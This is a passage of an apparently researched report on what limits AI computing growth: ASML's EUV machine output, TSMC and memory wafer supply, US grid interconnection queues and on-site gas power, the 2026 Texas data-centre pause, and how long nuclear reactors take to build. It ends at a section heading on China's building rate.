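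But extra money does not quickly produce more machines. An EUV tool has four main parts, each with a long supply chain of its own:

- Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego, makes the light source. A laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times, and the last and strongest pulse makes the tin give off EUV light.
- The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each tool. Each has many extremely thin coatings, and a slight flaw in one of them spoils the image.
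- A moving stage holds the mask, the stencil that carries the pattern.
- Another stage carries the wafer in the opposite direction. Both accelerate at up to nine times the force of gravity, yet successive layers on the wafer have to line up to within about three nanometres.

To supply 110 tools a year, Zeiss would need to make about 2,000 of these mirrors annually. Patel calls this work artisanal and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. New recruits would need long training. ASML has more than ten thousand suppliers, and a shortage of one part can delay the whole machine. China may have its own working EUV tools by 2030, but Patel doubts it will be making many.

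Suppliers are cautious too, because they remember earlier slumps. In his telling, the AI developers know how much they need, Nvidia orders slightly less than that, and each company further up the chain prepares for less again. Something like this happened with ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced of its DUV tools. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want, so output was weak in the first half of 2026. (ASML expects to catch up in the second half.)

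SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted capacity for 90 EUV tools a year by 2025. ASML shipped 44 that year, which could be a reason to doubt its target of 110. But shipments don't measure capacity, and having once prepared for 90 may have made it easier for ASML to speed up when orders arrived.

Recent events count against the strong version of the claim, because ASML can more than double its output, though it needs years of notice. Going from 44 machines to 110 in three years would be a 2.5-fold increase, and ASML's chief executive says both planned steps fit into the company's existing buildings. Its finance chief said in July that ASML was already studying the second step but did not yet have orders for 110 machines. Patel had allowed for only a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion.

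In July ASML thought its plans would roughly match demand. By October it expected to fall short in 2027 and 2028, and it is now looking for ways to exceed 110. Some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. Patel had suggested that a speculator could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten tools two years later, then sell that right once everyone noticed the shortage, though he doubted that ASML would agree. Early orders from real customers partly serve the same purpose, since they give ASML and Zeiss a reason to expand. ASML has also agreed higher prices with its main customers, but these will have their full effect only from 2028.

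### Phones and PCs have less to give up

Until recently, AI could grow faster than the chip industry because it used only a small share of advanced wafers. Phones and PCs used most of them, and manufacturers could switch production to AI chips without building anything. Switching has become harder now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory.

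The problem is clearest in memory. High-bandwidth memory is made from the same kind of wafer as ordinary memory (DRAM) but needs three to four times the wafer area per gigabyte, so a phone maker has to give up three or four gigabytes for each gigabyte that goes to an accelerator.

When phone sales fall, memory use falls proportionally less, because most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones with little memory. Patel forecast a drop from about 1.1 billion smartphones a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. An iPhone contains about 12 gigabytes of memory, which used to cost Apple around $50 and would cost around $150 at early 2026 prices. Apple can absorb the extra $100 or pass it on to customers, so it keeps buying, while makers of cheaper phones cut production.

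These transfers will continue as long as AI companies can outbid other buyers. Each one costs more and yields less than the last, and they will end once AI companies have bought the whole supply.

### Who has reserved TSMC's wafers

TSMC spent $30 billion to $40 billion a year on factories and equipment in the three years to 2025, about $100 billion in total. Patel's interviewer roughly guessed that it makes 150,000 three-nanometre wafers a month. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for about 33 GW of Rubin chips a year if TSMC made nothing else on those lines.

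TSMC's three-nanometre factories also make chips that aren't for AI, but fewer each year. Apple used most of the three-nanometre capacity in 2025. As Apple moves to two-nanometre chips, Nvidia is taking its place, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have more than 70 per cent of three-nanometre wafers by 2027. Nvidia secured this capacity by ordering before its rivals and signing contracts it could not cancel. Google raised its own orders late in 2025, when its AI business began growing quickly, but TSMC could offer it only 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026.

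TSMC considers risk as well as price when it allocates its existing wafers. It prefers to supply buyers of ordinary processors, whose demand grows slowly but steadily, before it serves the faster-growing but riskier market for AI chips. The same kind of caution slows ASML's suppliers.

Apple holds most of the two-nanometre capacity in 2026, and AMD, a rival of Nvidia, has a small part. Patel expects Apple's share to be close to half in 2027 and to fall sharply after that. The first customer for A16, a later version of the two-nanometre process, is an AI company rather than Apple. AI firms could not take over Apple's wafers immediately even if TSMC let them, because designing a chip for a new process takes more than a year.

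According to ASML, two-nanometre production was growing rapidly by July 2026, and its customers were still adding machines for three, four and five nanometres. Several customers had raised their investment plans for the year. Nvidia's Rubin depends on the older three-, four- and five-nanometre lines and needs no two-nanometre wafers.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the most pressing shortage in late 2026, and EUV tools are not the cause. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and had built hardly any new fabs for three or four years. AI models then began to process much longer texts and chains of reasoning, which take more memory because a model has to store intermediate results for the whole text while it writes an answer. Patel says this was foreseeable in 2024, but prices took about a year to react, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building.

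He expects little useful capacity from the new fabs before late 2027 or 2028, which fits the IEA's forecast. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* reports that one of the new fabs should produce its first wafers in the second half of 2028. Until then, manufacturers have no cleanroom space for more tools. To get more, Micron, one of the three big memory makers, bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older types of chip.

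Memory now accounts for about 30 per cent of what the largest technology companies invest. The money is starting to reach ASML, which expects its sales to memory makers to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. Memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of its equipment sales in the third quarter. When the new memory fabs open, they will compete with TSMC for the same EUV tools, which could turn a shortage of buildings into the shortage of machines that Patel predicts.

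### Ways round the machines

His interviewer objected that analysts have repeatedly announced hard limits on AI, and that companies have found a way round each. When the grid could not supply a data centre, for example, its owner put gas turbines on the site. Perhaps chip makers could get round a shortage of EUV machines by going back to older processes such as seven-nanometre, which need far fewer EUV passes or none. TSMC still has the fabs, and ASML makes about 130 immersion tools a year, twice its EUV output.

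The A100, a seven-nanometre Nvidia chip from 2020, does about a third as many calculations per second as a recent chip at the same numerical precision. That loss alone would be bearable. Patel replied that this comparison understates the gap, because large models run across many chips at once and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. In one test of a model running across many chips, the Blackwell generation was about 20 times faster than its predecessor, Hopper, although it was only two or three times faster at raw calculation.

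This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia makes both generations on much the same process. The 20-fold gain came from better design and faster links between chips, and some of that would carry over to a new seven-nanometre chip. He accepts this, and that buyers might turn to older processes if they became desperate enough. Those chips would cost more to run and use more electricity, so older fabs look like an expensive fallback that would increase the demand for power plants.

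Ordinary memory is a less promising substitute for high-bandwidth memory. It would yield three to four times as many gigabytes per wafer, but the accelerator would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of a chip's edge delivers at most 0.13. A slower service could in principle run on ordinary memory. Anthropic could already sell a slower service, at perhaps a quarter of the price for half the speed, but Patel thinks hardly anyone would want it.

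Demand could also fall. Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* points out that ASML's expected shortfall is based on customers' forecasts, which may change before the machines arrive, and that interest in ordering for 2030 does not guarantee a sale. Patel also has a commercial stake in the subject, because SemiAnalysis sells data on these shortages. About 60 per cent of its revenue comes from industry and 40 per cent from hedge funds. His numbers are therefore worth checking, and ASML's reports support most of them. The exception is the speed of the tools, which nobody outside the fabs can easily verify.

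A more serious difficulty is that fabs may run out before machines do. Rubin chips drawing 200 GW would take 11 million three-nanometre wafers a year, or more than 900,000 a month. That is six times the interviewer's guess at what TSMC makes now, and Patel himself says that no company produces a million wafers a month on any one process. The memory would take another 34 million wafers. If a fifth of today's memory wafers is enough for 20 to 30 GW, then 34 million is 1.3 to 2 times what the world's memory makers produce now. ASML's machines would become the limit only if TSMC and the memory makers built enough cleanrooms for all these wafers by 2030, and a fab needs to be under construction by about 2027 to make chips in volume by then.

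## The argument that electricity will set the limit, and the power that can be built sooner

Patel expects chips to run short before electricity does. Some buyers and sellers of those chips have said the opposite. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger clusters of chips if it had the energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that the supply of energy will limit the supply of AI. Anthropic has blamed a patchwork of regulations for "yearslong delays" to data centres, power plants and lines. All four companies would gain from quicker permits, so their statements are weak evidence on their own.

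*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, though as a premise rather than a finding.

People who hold this view may still think the United States has enough electricity overall. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, of University College Dublin, says the problem is timing, since companies build large campuses faster than utilities can upgrade the grid, often in rural areas where nobody planned for such a load. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, from May 2026, forecasts that data centres' share of American electricity demand will rise from about 5 per cent to 9 per cent by 2030. The planned power plants appear sufficient, but data centres may take nearly half of the new capacity, which would leave little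 to spare if electric cars or factories need more than expected.

Grid operators are worried too. ERCOT, which supplies 90 per cent of Texas's electricity, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest American grid, from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected needs.

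### The interconnection queue

Works in Progress argues that the country has the electricity but cannot get it to the data centres. Before a power plant or a large user joins the grid, the operator has to work out whether the lines and transformers can cope. Plants and users wait in separate queues, which work in similar ways:

1. The developer applies. Applying used to cost almost nothing, but many operators now ask for a larger deposit and proof that the developer has land to build on.
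2. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project attached, and estimates the cost of any upgrades. Many developers drop out when they see the price. Almost 40 per cent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
3. If the developer carries on, the operator works out how to make the physical connection and gives a second quote.
4. The two sign an interconnection agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time since the application was 34 months.
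5. The utility builds the upgrades, and the project connects.

The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Since the agreement took 34 of those months, paperwork and studies account for well over half of the wait. (The two medians cover different groups of projects, so the split is approximate.)

Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of all connection requests made since 2000, and withdrawals slow down the projects behind them. The operator studies each project on the assumption that earlier ones will go ahead and pay for their upgrades. If one drops out, the operator may have to repeat the later studies, and another project may have to pay for the upgrade. In an extreme case, the bill for a 242 MW wind farm rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running. Developers who can't predict the cost or the wait protect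 themselves by applying in several places at once, which lengthens the queue further.

Works in Progress was still using the 2023 medians in June 2026, but newer figures exist for the size of the queue. Data centres had asked to connect 143.5 GW to the Texas grid by October 2025. By August 2026 large users of all kinds had requested 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, so data centre requests had roughly tripled in ten months. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, counts more than 1,800 projects. The Texas grid's record demand is 91 GW, set in July 2026.

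Most of the 474 GW will never be built. If these users dropped out at the same 72 per cent rate, 133 GW would remain, which is still more than the record peak. An operator also can't tell in advance which projects are serious, so projects that will never be built delay the serious ones.

Several grids now study projects in groups, so that fewer calculations have to be redone when one withdraws, and three of the largest have proposed fast tracks for the most useful plants. Works in Progress proposes auctioning the fast-track places instead, because developers know things about their own projects that an official's scoring system would miss. Texas connects power plants before grid upgrades are finished, on condition that they switch off when the lines are full, and its queue moves faster than any other operator's. Other grids offer similar terms, but developers choose a guaranteed connection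 for 87 per cent of the capacity in those queues, because only plants with one are paid for being available at peak times.

### The case that power will follow the money

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, writing for the same institute in July 2026, explains why electricity supply should keep up. American power generation has barely grown for decades, and real electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. Utilities built little because demand barely grew, so the slow growth doesn't show that they can't build more. Now that AI companies will pay very high prices for chips, they can also pay enough to get new power plants built.

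Patel makes the same argument in more engineering detail. Combined-cycle turbines, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine, are the cheapest and most efficient way to burn gas, but only three companies make them at scale. When his interviewer mentioned that Elon Musk had found certain turbine blades sold out beyond 2030, Patel replied, "Just be inefficient. It's fine," and said there are many other ways to make electricity.

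Whether it is fine depends on what inefficient power adds to the cost of a data centre. Take one with 1 GW of computers, which costs about $50 billion. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a year. Cooling and electrical losses raise its draw to about 1.25 GW, and at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) the yearly electricity bill is

$$1{,}250{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times 0.06 \text{ dollars} \approx 660 \text{ million dollars}$$

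| Price of electricity | Electricity bill, per year | Bill plus hardware and building, per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents per kWh | $0.66 billion | $10.66 billion | |
| 12 cents per kWh | $1.31 billion | $11.31 billion | 6% |
| 18 cents per kWh | $1.97 billion | $11.97 billion | 12% |

Patel gets nearly the same answer for a single chip. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50, an increase of 7 per cent.

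The price of the generators also matters little. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel would accept alternatives at up to $3,500. The site might need 1.5 GW of generators, including spares for breakdowns and maintenance, so the more expensive ones would add $3 billion to a $50 billion project. Spread over ten years, that is less than 3 cents per kWh. If the price of power doubled from 6 to 12 cents per kWh, the increase would cover the generators and leave another 3 cents for the extra fuel.

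Renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, or roughly $1 billion a month. A company with its chips ready and no electricity therefore loses more in one month than it would by paying double for power all year. If the chips have not arrived either, it loses only the profit it would have made. This is why developers put up with noisy, wasteful generators, and why cheap electricity that arrives in ten years is of little use to them now.

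### What can be built sooner

The table compares power sources that can be built sooner. Most of the figures are Patel's. The four-month figure comes from xAI's data centre in Memphis, the solar power cost is an illustrative estimate worked out below, and the last row draws on a Duke University study.

| Source | Time to first power | Cost per kilowatt | Possible by 2030 | What may run short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
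| Combined-cycle gas turbines | Buyers are paying deposits for 2028 and 2029 | $1,500 | Perhaps 60 GW a year worldwide, for all customers | Turbines and their blades |
| Smaller turbines and engines | About 4 months in Memphis | Up to $3,500 | Tens of gigawatts of each type | Air permits, electricians |
| Fuel cells | No fixed figure, but production can grow quickly | Somewhat more than $1,500 | Tens of gigawatts | Factory capacity, gas supply |
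| Solar panels with batteries | Texas added about 5 GW of solar a year from 2021 to 2025 | About $7,000 for steady supply | Tens of gigawatts | Batteries that last through the night |
| Data centres that cut demand at peak times | Immediately, in principle | Little or nothing for generation | 76–100 GW in the United States | Grid rules, willing operators |

The figure of 60 GW a year for large turbines is hard to reconcile with Patel and Dean's older estimate, which put the same three companies' sales at about 100 GW over five years, a third of that rate. Power companies worldwide will also want many of these turbines, so the turbines can't be the main source of power for AI.

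Smaller generators already power some data centres. When xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, the grid could reportedly deliver only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as a backup once the utility upgraded the lines. Other developers are doing the same with adapted jet engines, large piston engines and ship engines, which the cloud company Nebius is using to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment and says they hold orders for hundreds of gigawatts from data centres. He expects about half of all new capacity to be on-site by the end of the decade.

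His order book is not public, and a published count is lower. Particle News, citing Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports at least 57 on-site gas plants with a total capacity of about 73 GW, some built and others only proposed. That would still cover most of the 100 GW that American AI data centres might need by 2030. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that gas-fired power for AI will require American gas production to rise by 10 to 20 per cent, just as new export terminals add a similar amount of demand. It considers this technically feasible and expects institutions and regulators to cause most of the trouble.

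Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Patel favours their leading maker, Bloom Energy, because it can expand its factories and recover the cost quickly.

Solar power is cheap by day, but a data centre also runs at night. If panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, a steady kilowatt requires 5 kW of panels, plus about 16 kWh of batteries to cover the dark hours. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt for panels and $150 per kWh for batteries, that costs $7,400. The owner saves on gas for decades, but would still need another source during a week of cloud. Both solar and batteries can grow fast. In Texas, the peak output of solar farms rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to nearly 30 GW in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW.

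The option in the last row requires no new power plants. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption during those hours, equivalent to 22 hours at full power. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the figure from the Duke study at roughly 100 GW, more than all American nuclear plants supply. Varun Sivaram, a fellow there who was launching a company to promote the technique, told Mother Jones (2025) that the study had "proved" this could be done "by doing absolutely nothing".

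For a gigawatt data centre that rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, 0.25 per cent is about $25 million to $33 million. That is a trivial price for skipping a wait of several years, but Ostrovsky remarks that if it were easy, data centres would have started already. The grid operator has to trust them to switch off on time, and chatbot users notice when the service stops answering. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that an advisory board to the US energy secretary thinks some users' requests could be moved to regions with power to spare, but the grid would still need new plants. It is also impossible to tell from a national total whether the line to a particular site has room.

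Patel applies the idea to the whole American grid. He thinks enough batteries and rarely used gas plants to cover peaks in demand would free 20 per cent of the grid's capacity, or about 200 GW. He admits that the regulation would not be easy.

Data centres may need all of his power sources. If chip production grows from about 25 GW in 2026 to the 200 GW a year he calculates for 2030, they will need roughly 570 GW of additional power over those five years. The United States now has over 70 per cent of AI data centres, and at that share it would need about 400 GW. The grid's 200 GW would cover half, and on-site power would have to provide the rest. If demand instead reaches the 100 GW that Ostrovsky forecasts by 2030, either flexible data centres or on-site gas could meet almost all of it.

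Even if the machines are available, companies need workers to install them. Patel's interviewer recalled that the Abilene site employed 5,000 people at its peak. At the same rate, 100 GW would take more than 400,000 workers, in a country with perhaps 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous" constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again, but he does not think a shortage of workers will stop the build-out. Companies could reduce the work on site by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, cooling units and two-megawatt power blocks, and ship them ready to plug in.

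So far, the largest sites are getting their power. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Kern (2026) writes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene by September 2026, with a capacity of 618 MW. That is about twice the site's capacity in April. Technology companies have also signed nuclear contracts, including one to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, but the growth so far has not required them.

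### Household bills, air pollution and local opposition

AI companies can afford expensive electricity, but they share the grid with households, and the effect on household bills is disputed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that prices tended to be lower in states where demand had grown, presumably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the lines. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, often saw smaller price increases than the national average.

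Wholesale prices on the PJM grid were 76 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame PJM's demand forecasts rather than the demand itself. Prices rose much less in Texas, which has also gained many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

The queue adds to these costs. In 2025 PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before, while many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to connect. Works in Progress calculates that connecting 30 per cent of them would have cut the auction's cost by 63 per cent.

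On-site power avoids the queue for a grid connection but pollutes the air. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near the xAI data centre after the turbines arrived. The turbines reportedly had no pollution controls. Patel accepted that air permits are a challenge, but said in March that the Trump administration had made them much easier to get and that developers could skip a lot of red tape by going to Texas.

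Local benefits are often smaller than promised. Oracle's representatives have spoken of 1,000 permanent jobs at Abilene, though Kern also cites an estimate of about 100. The town's sales tax revenue rose 34 per cent in the year to May, and rents have risen by nearly half.

Opposition has already led to bans on new data centres. New York imposed a year-long halt on new projects in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections as ERCOT Queue Tops 1,800*. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that in September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

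### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped regulators from approving any new data-centre connection to the ERCOT grid until they had audited every project in the queue, even though Texas was supposed to be the easy place to build. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose their finances and owners, their power and water use, and how they would limit noise, light and traffic.

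After the governor's order, ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, a study that would have tried a new method. It would have examined the first group of large users together to work out how much power each could have. To take part, most of them had to deposit $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). For a one-gigawatt data centre that is $50 million, a thousandth of what the centre costs, so the deposit would hardly have deterred a well-funded speculator.

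National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) reports that data centres that made all their own power were exempt from the pause. In practice the exemption lasted seven weeks, because on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that gas turbines need. After two campaign groups noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits, it shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications.

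Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the state passed stricter laws. But the environmental agency resumed its normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after the governor's letter. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX appears to have received the first permit, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase.

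Those permits do not include a grid connection. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, ERCOT's full findings are due on 10 December and regulators will meet about them on 17 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and could stop everything again. The pause has so far delayed developers by only a few months. But it counts against Patel's confidence in Texas, because one politician closed both the quick route and the slow one within two months.

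The state has also tightened its rules for connecting to the grid. A 2025 law requires large users to prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests, pay for most of the upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. The last condition pushes data centres towards the flexibility that the Duke study recommends, though an emergency cut-off is cruder than a planned reduction in power use.

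### Demand that may not appear

Predictions of a power shortage depend on demand forecasts, which are easier to inflate than to check. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said in June that much of the 474 GW "will not actually come here". ERCOT's chief executive had said in April that he expected less growth than ERCOT had forecast. The shortage forecast for 2028 may therefore shrink once the audit removes duplicate and speculative projects. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials thought the pause could affect the next long-term forecast.

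Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst known for his work on efficiency, argued in May 2025 that the prospects for growth in AI's electricity demand were limited and highly uncertain, and that the financial risk was larger than AI's likely share of demand would suggest. A utility may build lines and power plants for a data centre that never opens, or that opens and cannot pay its bills, leaving other customers to cover the cost. Lovins wanted special rules to protect those customers, and thought AI data centres would do best with renewable power, which developers can build quickly.

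Others shared his doubts about the numbers. Koomey and Masanet complained in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many assessments of AI's effects lack rigour. Early in 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy described the mood around new demand as "irrational exuberance". Days after Donald Trump announced the Stargate project, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shaken investors with a capable model that it said was cheap to train.

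Efficiency has improved enormously since then, but demand for power has not fallen. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation, but S&P Global reports that each one draws up to 2.3 kW, about twice as much as before. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and more customers have outweighed such savings. So far, total national demand has not matched what Lovins expected.

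His warning about who pays has held up better, as the disputes over PJM's prices and the Texas queue show. Who pays also affects how soon power arrives. A guest on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast explained that a utility that can't tell which proposed data centres will be built may build too much and raise everyone's bills, or build too little and make the grid less reliable. Regulators who fear the first mistake will make developers pay more in advance, and a developer that can't wait will buy its own generators. These can be ordered a few hundred megawatts at a time and, unlike a half-built reactor, can be resold if the boom ends.

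## How long reactors take to build

Developers buy gas generators partly because they expect a reactor to take about ten years. For construction time alone, from first concrete to first grid connection, there is equally good evidence in the worldwide record for six years and for ten.

The lower figure comes from *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?*, by the data researcher Hannah Ritchie in Sustainability by Numbers. She used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reactor database and added data from Wikipedia. Reactors begun in 1990 or later took a median of 5.7 years and a mean of 6.5 to build, and 89 per cent took less than ten. None took less than four years or more than 15. For all reactors since the 1950s, the median is 6.3 years and the mean 7.5, so she sees no sign that construction has slowed worldwide. She also found no clear link between a reactor's size and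 its building time, except perhaps for very small reactors.

The higher figure comes from an annual survey coordinated by Mycle Schneider, a Paris consultant who is often critical of the industry. Reactors completed from 2014 to 2023 took about ten years on average, according to Statista's *Mean construction time for global nuclear reactors completed between 2014 and 2023*. LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026) reports that, in the survey's 2026 edition, the 16 reactors that joined the grid from 2023 to 2025 took 10.9 years on average and all missed their original schedules.

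The industry's own figures are similar. The World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance* lists seven reactors that joined the grid in 2024 after 61 to 204 months of construction, with an average of 9.5 years. The campaign group WISE International (2025) quotes an average of 9.6 years for the same seven from Schneider's survey, so critics and supporters of nuclear power roughly agree on how long these reactors took to build. Among the reactors that joined the grid in 2025, China's Zhangzhou 2 was the quickest to build, at 62 months, and India's Rajasthan 7 the slowest, at 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

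### Why six and ten can both be right

Ritchie measures construction time until commercial operation, which usually comes some months after the first grid connection. That end date makes her figures slightly higher, so it cannot explain why they are lower.

The main difference is that she groups reactors by the year construction began, while Schneider's survey groups them by the year they joined the grid. His method includes projects from the 1970s and 1980s whose owners stopped work for years before resuming it. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee entered service in 2016, 43 years after construction began, because the government had decided midway that it no longer needed the power. Mochovce 3 in Slovakia, begun in the 1980s, joined the grid in 2023 after about 38 years. The ten-year average covers a decade in which about seven reactors a year joined the grid, so these two were about 3 per cent of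 the total. Without them, the average would fall to about nine years. Leaving out Mochovce 3 also cuts the newer average of 10.9 years to about nine.

The average construction time also depends on which countries are building. China connected 51 of the world's 104 new reactors between 2005 and 2024. The seven reactors connected in 2024 took an average of 9.5 years to build, but the three in China averaged 5.9 years, while the four in France, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States averaged just over 12.

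The average build time of reactors completed in a given year also depends on how many reactors began construction in each earlier year. Suppose half of all reactors take five years to build and half take 12, for a true average of 8.5 years. If ten reactors begin construction in 2010 and four in 2017, five slow reactors from 2010 and two fast ones from 2017 join the grid in 2022, and the average for that year is ten years. If four begin in 2010 and ten in 2017, the average is seven years.

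Builders started many more reactors around 2010 than in the late 2010s, which probably pushed up recent average construction times. Starts have since risen again, mostly in China, so the worldwide average will probably fall over the next few years even if nobody builds any faster.

### Reactors missing from the averages

Ritchie's figures are too low because she could count only reactors that had entered service by March 2023. Suppose construction starts on ten reactors in 2015, and eight take six years while two take 14. In 2023 the average for the finished reactors would be six years, but the final average for all ten would be 7.6.

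She warned that some unfinished projects were running late, and her two European examples have since been delayed further. Flamanville 3 in France, which she expected to take around 16 years, took 17 just to reach the grid. Hinkley Point C in England would have taken about a decade if its first reactor had opened in 2027, but its builder now expects 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear power promised to fuel AI*. Still, adding the reactors that joined the grid from 2023 to 2025, except Mochovce 3, would raise the mean for her group from 1990 onwards only slightly, from 6.5 years to about 6.8, if that group contained 100 to 150 reactors.

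Neither average includes abandoned reactors, because they have no completion date. *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (Schneider, Hazemann and colleagues, 2025) lists 69 reactors as under construction in 2013, and their owners have since abandoned six. At that rate, a buyer has a nearly 9 per cent chance of waiting years and getting no electricity.

Sources sometimes disagree about whether a reactor is still under construction. Schneider and colleagues took Japan off their list after confirming that neither of its two supposed building sites was active, while the IEA still counts two reactors there. Schneider and colleagues also treat a small Argentine reactor, begun in 2014, as abandoned, but the IEA's latest outlook still lists small reactors in Argentina as under construction, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026).

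In mid-2025, 63 reactors were under construction and had been for an average of 5.3 years. Many were far from finished, so this average doesn't show how long a reactor takes to build. Two old projects may also raise it considerably. Mochovce 4 was begun in 1985, and Bushehr 2 in Iran was begun in 1976 and then left alone for 40 years. If the average counts both from their first start, they account for 1.4 of the 5.3 years.

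Builders' forecasts are a poor substitute for the missing data. According to schedules from a year earlier, 14 reactors were due to start up in 2024, but only seven did. Thirteen were due in 2025, and four joined the grid. In at least six of the 11 countries with reactors under construction, every project was late.

### Country by country

The table shows the most recent reactors separately from the longer record, where one exists. The long-run averages for Japan and India are Ritchie's. Those for China and South Korea come from Tim Gregory, a nuclear chemist who supports nuclear power, in ENR's *Are Nuclear Power Projects Finishing Faster Than in the 1970s and '80s?*. The figures for Russia and the first three Emirati reactors are calculated from the IAEA's dates.

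| Country | Reactors counted | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| China | 51 since 1990 | Median under 6 years |
| China | 3 in 2024 | 5.1, 5.3 and 7.3 years |
| South Korea | 27 since the 1970s | Typically under 6 years |
| South Korea | Newest 3 | More than 8 years |
| Japan | About 60, the last in 2009 | Average under 5 years |
| Russia | 4 large reactors, 2016–2020 | 8.1 to 10.5 years |
| India | About 25 in all | Average 10 years |
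| India | 2 in 2024 and 2025 | 13.2 and 13.6 years |
| United Arab Emirates | 4, 2020–2024 | 8.0 to 8.6 years |
| France | 58 from the 1970s to the 1990s | Around 7 years for many |
| France | 1 in 2024 | 17 years |
| United States | Vogtle 1 and 2, from the 1980s | About 11 years |
| United States | 3 since 2000 | About 10 years for Vogtle 3 and 4; 43 for Watts Bar 2 |

Several countries that now build reactors slowly, or not at all, used to build them quickly. Gregory puts Europe's median construction time at seven years and two months in the 1970s and 1980s and, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, at 13 years. Japan has the shortest average construction time, but it has not finished a reactor since 2009, so its record is a weak guide to how long the next one would take. The Los Angeles Times expects it to take more than a decade.

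The United Arab Emirates had never built a reactor before, but it bought a South Korean design, hired South Korean builders, and finished each unit in about the time that South Korea's newest reactors took at home. A newcomer can evidently get much of the experience it lacks from abroad. Building reactors without a break is not enough to build them fast. India has done so for decades and finished one in five years in the early 2000s, yet its two latest took more than 13 years each.

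### China's building rate

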